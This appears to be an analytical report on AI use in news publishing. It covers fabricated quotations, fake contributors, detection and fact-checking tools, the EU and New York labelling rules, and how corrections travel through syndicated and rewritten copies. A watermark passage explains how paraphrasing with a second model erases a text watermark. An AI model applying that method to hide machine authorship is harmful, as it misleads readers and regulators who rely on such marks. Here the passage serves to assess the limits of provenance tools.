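These rules serve different purposes. Tobitt mentions no factual error in the Financial Times, Crikey, Sydney Morning Herald and Wall Street Journal cases. The editors disagreed about whether readers of an opinion piece are entitled to the author's own prose or only the author's own argument. A ban on AI drafting directly protects the author's own prose, but it helps accuracy only indirectly, because columnists can make false claims without AI.

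The New York Times book review is the case most relevant to sameness. A freelancer reviewed the novel *Watching Over Her* with the help of an AI tool, which put wording from the Guardian's review of the same book into his draft. He didn't notice, and the Times found out only when a reader pointed out the resemblance. The newspapers had commissioned independent reviews, but Times readers got part of the Guardian's. Plagiarism software might have found the overlap before publication if the tool had kept enough of the Guardian's wording.

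Outsiders uncovered several of the other breaches too. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, publicly criticised the Crikey article, and social media users raised suspicions about the Wall Street Journal column. Crikey admitted that it had not sent its contributor the guidelines before she wrote. In Germany, two outlets deleted articles because of undisclosed AI use, and the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel explained that AI may not take over the core of its work (DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026)). Editors usually can't see how a writer produced a text, so a rule on drafting depends mainly on the writer's honesty and fear of exposure.

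Rules on quotations are easier to enforce than bans on AI drafting because an editor can ask to see the transcript. Ars Technica already banned unlabelled AI-generated material when it published the invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog. The reporter had intended to use the tool only to extract real quotations, which the ban did not clearly cover. The revised policy forbids using AI to "generate, extract, or summarise" material that the site then attributes to a named person, including paraphrases. Reporters must take such material from interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents they have reviewed.

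The New York Times appears to be stricter about AI with freelancers than with its own reporters, judging by its handling of one staff error. In May 2026 it reminded freelancers not to submit AI-modified material or put their material into AI tools. An earlier story by the paper's Canada bureau chief had included an invented quotation in which Pierre Poilievre called politicians who had switched parties "turncoats", a word he had not used. The editors' note faulted the reporter for not checking the AI tool's output but did not object to the tool itself. A spokesperson told Columbia Journalism Review that the reminder to freelancers was unrelated to recent events.

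### Checking the writer

The Ottawa Citizen added two conditions for new opinion writers after finding that it had published the invented commentator Daniel Robson three times. Writers must live in Ottawa or spend time there often, and they must meet a staff journalist in person and pose for a photograph. Robson had told the paper that he was in France and that dental surgery prevented him from talking. He broke off contact when the editors insisted on meeting him.

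The Citizen's check on writers is the hardest to fake of those editors have described, but it also has the biggest drawbacks. It takes up a journalist's time for every new contributor, and it excludes a genuine expert in Vancouver or an exile who cannot travel. That may be acceptable for a city newspaper's opinion pages, which exist partly to publish local voices, but an international magazine could not work that way. The Citizen has not said how many writers the rule has turned away, so nobody can yet judge whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

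Checking a writer's past work fails when an impostor uses a real journalist's name. In 2026 Science magazine published an article by someone impersonating the British freelance journalist Caroline Williams, whose published work would have reassured any editor who looked her up. Editors and sources had dealt with the impostor only by email. Science learned of the impersonation three months later from warnings the real Williams had posted online, and has been trying to recover the £1,000 fee. It has found no specific errors in the article, but two quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. John Travis, the managing news editor for Science, said that editors will need to speak to writers by phone and video, but that this is probably not a perfect system either.

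Ordinary editing would also catch some of these writers. Wired admitted that its article by the invented "Margaux Blanchard" had not gone through a proper fact-check or an edit by a senior editor, though first-time contributors should generally get both. The Toronto magazine The Grind caught its suspect articles before printing them. Its editors asked writers for their sources, and some supplied fake phone numbers and addresses for people they said they had interviewed. The magazine had to delay the issue and now fact-checks drafts earlier.

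### Detection software

The Grind's editors now also use AI detection software. Kevin Edwards, opinion editor of the Mississippi Free Press, rejected it after his paper published a fake writer, saying detectors "aren't very reliable". His objection looks out of date for articles that a model wrote from scratch. The highest false alarm rate researchers have measured for the detector Pangram on news and opinion writing is about 0.1%. At that rate, a paper that screened the 310 opinion pieces in Semafor's test would expect about 0.3 false accusations against human writers. Detection remains less reliable for text that a model has only reworked.

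A flag also doesn't show whether anyone broke a rule. Pangram rated the hedge fund founder's column in The Wall Street Journal 100% AI and the economist's column in the Financial Times 79%, but only one of the two newspapers regarded the AI use as a breach. A score doesn't measure accuracy either, because both models and people can write false articles. Some suppliers have nevertheless cited detection as quality control. In 2023 AdVon Commerce assured the publisher of Sports Illustrated that its writers and editors followed a policy of using anti-AI software on all content, but the articles carried invented bylines.

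Software that detects fake pictures can produce mostly false alarms, because few of the pictures a newsroom receives are fake. The BBC's verification team has built a tool that detects deepfake photographs with 90% accuracy, according to Attard and colleagues. If this means that it correctly classifies nine in ten fakes and nine in ten real photographs, and a newsroom receives 1,000 pictures, 20 of them fake, the tool would flag 18 fakes and 98 real photographs. Only about one flag in six would be correct, but the tool would still reduce the number of pictures that need close attention from 1,000 to 116.

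Unless editors run every picture through a detection tool, they check only the ones they suspect. In May 2026 The Sun, the Telegraph, the Daily Mail, the New York Post and other titles published an AI-altered image of Thai policemen dressed in drag for a drug arrest. The image came from a police station's Facebook page, which editors had little reason to doubt.

### Automated fact-checking

Der Spiegel, the German news magazine, has one of the world's largest fact-checking departments but still can't check every article it publishes. The Online News Association's *Enhancing Fact-Checking with AI at Der Spiegel* describes a prototype that the magazine's staff built to take over the first stage of checking. A fact-checker pastes in an article, and a language model extracts the statements that need checking, such as names, dates and places. AI agents then compare each statement with the model's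 knowledge and the results of web searches. Each statement receives a confidence score, and a person investigates those with low scores.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an article contains 40 checkable statements, one of them false, and that the software flags 80% of false statements and 10% of true ones. The fact-checker would then have about five statements to look up on average, instead of 40. But the software would miss the false statement one time in five, and a fact-checker with limited time would probably concentrate on the flagged statements. Der Spiegel has published no error rates, so the real figures could be much better or worse. The tool was still in beta when the case study appeared.

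Web searches can also mislead fact-checking software when many sites have copied the same error. Outdated knowledge causes other mistakes. Ground News' *Don't Believe Everything AI Tells You* summarises an article in South Africa's Mail & Guardian about one such case. In July 2025, an AI fact-checker marked as correct a sentence describing Dave McCormick as a hopeful candidate for the U.S. Senate, although he was already a senator.

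In February 2026, fact-checkers at Full Fact began a more regular trial. Just before publishing their verdict on a claim, they put a neutral question about it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models, so the models could not simply repeat Full Fact's article. Some models wrongly placed pictures and footage in Iran or Israel, and others accepted AI-generated political banners as real or a fake council poster as official. Full Fact concluded that such models are not a foolproof way to check claims, especially in breaking news. The models would probably do better on the routine facts in an ordinary article, because the claims in the trial had already fooled people.

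Fact-checkers on a conference panel covered by the European Journalism Observatory's *Fact-checking* said they use AI to save time but leave journalistic decisions to people.

Comparing a draft with its source is easier than checking whether it is true, because the software needs only one text. Checking quotations doesn't require a language model. A program can search the transcript or source article for each passage in quotation marks and list those it can't find. This would have flagged the invented quotations in Ars Technica and The New York Times. It would not have flagged the sentence in the Sacramento Bee if the words were accurate but came from a different woman.

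To check text outside quotation marks, software has to judge whether the source supports a reworded claim, as the BBC's assessors did by hand. No news organisation appears to have published an error rate for software that does this. Newsrooms can also try to prevent errors by instructing the model to preserve names and figures, which reduced losses in the Danish simulation. The BBC gives its journalists a single approved prompt for summaries, so it can test one set of instructions thoroughly, but it has not published a comparison with other prompts.

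### Checking what suppliers send

An error that a news agency fails to catch reaches all its clients. On 15 October 2025 Norway's national agency, NTB, published a report on the telecoms company Telenor's annual security review, released that morning. According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, NTB soon withdrew the report because it contained false quotations and a false source. NTB could have checked the quotations against Telenor's document, but it was working early in the morning on a story its clients could publish within minutes.

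The "Heat Index" freelancer used AI despite King Features' ban on AI-written material, and the company has since ended its relationship with him. Tobitt reports that the Sun-Times now requires licensed material from outside suppliers to meet its editorial standards. The Inquirer said it was looking at ways to improve its vetting of supplements. Neither paper has said who will do the checking or how long it will take.

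## Labels, source records and corrections after publication

Once a newsroom releases a story, its editors lose control of what others do with it. They can still send information with the text, such as a note that AI wrote it, a record of who reported it, or a correction notice. This information is usually separate from the story's sentences, so it is easily lost when someone copies or rewrites only the sentences.

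### How often newspapers disclose AI use

In their audit of American newspapers, Russell and colleagues read 200 of the articles that the detector flagged and looked for any mention of AI. They found a mention in seven, or 3.5%. With a sample this small, the true share among flagged articles could be from about 2% to 7%.

They also searched for the newspapers' rules on AI. Of 200 outlets, 186 had no public policy, 12 allowed AI and two banned it. One of the two, the student newspaper The Michigan Daily, warns staff that it can fire them for using generative AI to produce content. The widely quoted finding that 94% of publishers did not disclose AI use comes from this search. It combines the 186 outlets without a public policy and the two that banned AI, and it describes policies, not labels on articles.

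A newspaper may fail to label text written with a chatbot because the editor doesn't know one was used. A company may have used one to draft a press release, or a freelancer may have used one without saying so.

Editors who do know that an article is AI-generated have a reason not to disclose it. Russell and colleagues cite surveys by the Pew Research Center in which 76% of Americans thought it important to know whether a text is AI-generated, and 56% said they would have less confidence in an article if they knew AI had written it. A newspaper that labels its AI-written articles could therefore be trusted less than a competitor that uses the same tools without labels. But these surveys measure how people expect to react, and someone skimming the news on a phone may not notice the label.

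A label that only mentions AI is also a weak guide to accuracy. Suppose the 41% and 5% error rates from Russell and colleagues' fact-check held for the whole audit. Of every 1,000 articles, 52 would be AI-generated, about 21 of them with a false or unsupported claim, and 909 would be human-written, about 45 of them with such a claim. The other 39 would be mixed. Even perfect labelling would mark only about a third of the faulty articles, and checkers would find no fault in most of the labelled ones. Readers would have reason to be more careful with labelled articles, but not to be less careful with the others.

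### The European rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, makes some labels compulsory. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write or alter a text, and publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, must disclose the AI's role.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly enough to cover nearly all AI news. The term includes politics, public health, consumer safety and any scientific or economic development that people may reasonably debate. One example is an AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of a journalist's article about a town council decision. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

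The publisher can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission requires a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. An editor's cursory approval does not count as review, nor does correcting the grammar, having a second AI system edit the text, or pointing to an editorial policy.

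The Sacramento Bee's rewritten article would therefore probably have needed no label in Europe, because its reporters had reviewed it, even though they missed the mistake. An article with the compulsory label should be one that nobody has properly checked, so the label is a stronger warning than a general note that AI helped. But readers would have to know the rule to understand this, and the warning is weaker if outlets also label text they have reviewed.

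If an AI system rewords a text after an editor has signed it off, the exception for reviewed text no longer applies. So when a news agency's editor approves a story and a client has a model shorten it, the client must review the new version or label it. The duty falls on whoever used the AI. The Commission only encourages companies that merely pass on other people's content to preserve any label. If a syndication company sold an unreviewed AI article to 20 European papers, the company would have to disclose the use of AI, for instance through a contract requiring the papers to print the label. The papers would probably have no duty under the Act.

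The text rule doesn't cover a news summary that an AI assistant shows only to the person who asked for it, because nobody has published it. Other parts of Article 50 require the assistant's maker to let people know that they are dealing with AI and to mark the output so that software can recognise it.

The labelling requirement for texts goes by publication date, so an article that a model wrote in July but a site published in August needs a label. Companies whose AI systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

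Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized businesses. The owner of an AI-run news site with a turnover of €200,000 therefore risks at most €6,000 per fine, which may not deter someone who can open another site in an afternoon.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, explains how to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that news companies that sign may rely on their existing editorial procedures to claim the exception. This spares newsrooms a second set of procedures, but authorities will mostly have to take an editor's word that somebody read the article closely.

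### The New York bill

American lawmakers have moved more slowly. The New York legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026 with support from both parties and the Writers Guild of America, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* (2026). As of 1 October, Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign the bill. No other state then had a law on how newsrooms may use AI, according to the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion piece from a think tank that favours limited government.

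The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous label at the top of any news content that generative AI "substantially" created. It would exempt content eligible for copyright registration. The state's attorney general could ask a court for an order against the publisher and a fine of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later offence. The law would take effect 60 days after enactment.

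Earlier versions of the bill also had sections on disclosure to newsroom staff, oversight of AI systems and workplace protections, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025). The final bill dropped those sections but still declares a strong government interest in preserving human news work.

R Street objects that the bill does not define "substantially", and that federal officials decide case by case whether a work made partly with AI qualifies for copyright. An editor would have to judge whether each article qualifies, and a cautious one might label everything or give up AI. Only large publishers could afford lawyers to help. The objection is strong, because copyright law was never meant to measure how much help a reporter had. One state senator also voted against the bill because he feared it could violate the First Amendment.

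Supporters of the bill can point to a false story about it. Its Senate sponsor, Patricia Fahy, recalled in The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026) that soon after she introduced it in July 2025, a website published a clearly AI-written story announcing that it had passed. The site named no directors and no source. A label would have warned readers, but a site like that is the least likely to obey the law.

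Hochul's veto of a different AI bill gives only a slight hint of how she might view the FAIR News Act. The bill, which she vetoed in November, would have required AI platforms to warn users about possible errors. As Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, she objected to its "one-size-fits-all approach", partly because it would have covered artistic work that nobody takes for fact. The FAIR News Act covers a narrower field, but its definition of news media includes entertainment programming.

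The European rule depends on whether a person checked the text, while the New York bill depends on whether a person wrote it. The same article can therefore need a label in one place but not the other.

| Case | EU rule | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| A model drafts an article from council minutes, and an editor checks every fact but changes little | No label | Probably a label |
| A reporter writes an article, and a model polishes it after the final edit | Label, if the changes are substantive and nobody reviews them | Probably no label |
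| A model writes an article and nobody reads it before publication | Label | Label |
| A newspaper reprints a supplier's unlabelled, unreviewed AI article | The supplier must disclose; the newspaper probably need not | Probably a label, since the bill covers anything an outlet disseminates |

The last row may matter most to readers of copied news, because New York's approach would make the outlet where they see the story responsible for the label.

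### Credit lines and story numbers

A label about AI doesn't show where the facts came from. Credit lines traditionally show this, but outlets were dropping them long before language models. Boumans and colleagues cite research from Greece, Australia and the Netherlands in which outlets lightly rewrote agency copy and credited either no one or one of their own journalists. An editor can also easily lose the credit line by accident when copying the body of a story into another program.

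Agencies also keep a data file for each story, which readers never see. The file typically includes an identifier that stays the same as long as the story exists, a version number, and a status such as "usable" or "cancelled". If a client's publishing system stores the identifier, it can match version 2 to the page it built from version 1. This works very well, but not for text that somebody has copied out of the system.

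### Why rewriting breaks a signed record

Content credentials are a sturdier version of the same idea. They follow C2PA, a standard named after the industry group that wrote it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When an agency publishes a photograph, its software computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs it together with a statement about who made the picture and when. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so anyone can tell that the file has changed since the agency signed it. If a newspaper crops the photograph in software that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed entry, which points back to the original.

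A rewritten article loses its source record much more easily than an edited picture does. A picture is normally shared as a file that has room for the record, while text is often copied and pasted without the record attached to its page. Even a record hidden among the characters would disappear when a model writes new sentences. Matching software can help trace a cropped picture that has lost its record, because most of the image is still there, but a thorough rewrite may share no sentence with its source, leaving little to match.

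Watermarks, which hide a signal in the content itself, have a similar weakness in text. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each word, and the model chooses more often from the favoured half. If ordinary text draws 50% of its words from that half and marked text draws 70%, a 200-word article would have about 100 favoured words unmarked and 140 marked, a gap that chance would almost never produce. If a second model without a watermark then replaces 80% of the words in the marked article, the 40 remaining words include about 28 favoured ones and the 160 new words include about 80, for a total of 108. Unmarked text has at least 108 favoured words about one time in seven, so almost no evidence of the watermark remains.

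If a journalist wrote the original story, it had no watermark. The model that rewrites it may add one, but that would show only that a machine produced the wording, not which agency did the reporting.

Europe's code of practice, which calls for AI companies to use both signed metadata and hidden watermarks, has the same limits. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, says that C2PA is the only technology that fits the description of signed metadata and that no method yet meets all four of the Act's tests (effective, reliable, robust and interoperable). Companies that sign the code promise to keep existing marks, where feasible, when their systems transform somebody's content. That helps with an uploaded photograph but does little for pasted text, which usually has no marks to keep.

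The law firm PLMJ reports that the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as one of the less reliable methods and gives only specialists access to it. According to a commentary on Mondaq, an earlier draft let companies rely on logs or fingerprints of their systems' output when neither metadata nor watermarks worked, and gave text as an example. A log can confirm that a model wrote a passage if the passage is unchanged, but it would be less useful after an editor had reworked the text.

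The European Commission does not require AI companies to record a text's full history, including its origin and later changes, though the code encourages it. An AI rewrite of an AP story could therefore comply with the law and still give readers no way to discover that AP did the reporting.

Newsrooms that build their own rewriting tools can keep a source record more easily, because the record doesn't have to pass through the model. The tool can store the identifier of the article it fetched next to the new version and add the credit line automatically. This would work for a tool like McClatchy's, which starts from a known story. It wouldn't help when a reporter pastes wire copy into a chatbot, and the operator of a site that depends on other outlets' work has no reason to keep the record.

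### How a correction reaches clients

When an agency finds a mistake, it sends its clients a new version of the story with a note explaining the error. If the story cannot be corrected, the agency withdraws it and sends clients a notice, which journalists call a "kill", asking them to remove it. Norway's NTB withdrew its report on Telenor in this way.

How an agency's correction reaches readers depends on how each client used the story. A website that publishes the agency's feed automatically may update the text the same way. An editor who cut the story and added a local quotation has to read the notice and change the page by hand. A newspaper that has already printed the story can only run a correction the next day. A site that took the story from a client's page, as RNA News did with the Guardian's first version of the drone story, is not on the list of clients the agency notifies.

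Some outlets fix mistakes without announcing it. When somebody noticed the faulty sentence in the Sacramento Bee's AI-generated version, the paper removed the sentence but published no correction, apparently against McClatchy's own policy, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Earlier readers and any sites that had rewritten the article therefore had no notice of the change. The New York Times handled its invented Poilievre quotation better, because its editors' note told readers what had gone wrong.

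### One correction, step by step

Suppose an agency reports at 9:00 that an AI model failed 30% of its safety tests, when the correct figure is 3%. If its clients are as quick as the Dutch news sites were, half of the online copies are up by 9:12. The AI company complains at 9:20, and at 9:30 the agency sends version 2 with the same identifier and a note about the figure.

By then, 50 websites have published the story. The numbers below are invented, and the share each group corrects is a guess based on how hard the corrections would be.

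| How the site got the story | Copies | What has to happen | Corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic agency feed | 20 | The system matches the identifier and replaces the text | 19 | 1 |
| An editor adapted the agency text | 12 | The editor reads the note and changes the page | 9 | 3 |
| The client's language model rewrote it | 8 | Somebody remembers that the page came from this story | 4 | 4 |
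| Another site rewrote a client's version | 10 | The operator happens to see the correction | 1 | 9 |

After the correction, 17 of the 50 copies still have the wrong figure, and 13 of those are rewrites. The rewrites are also the hardest to find. A model may have turned "30%" into "nearly a third", so an editor who searches the site for "30%" finds nothing. The agency can't find them by searching the web for its own sentences either, because the model has reworded them.

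Storing the identifier would help the eight clients that used a model, because their systems could list every page built from the story. If seven of them, instead of four, then fixed the figure, 14 wrong copies would remain. The nine copies on other sites would not change.

A client can repair a rewritten page by hand or by running the corrected story through the model again. The model may word other sentences differently and introduce a new mistake, and in Europe an editor would have to review or label the new AI text. Changing "nearly a third" to "3%" by hand is quicker and safer, as long as the editor also checks the rest of the page for places that repeat the error without a number, such as a headline saying that a model "routinely" fails its safety tests.
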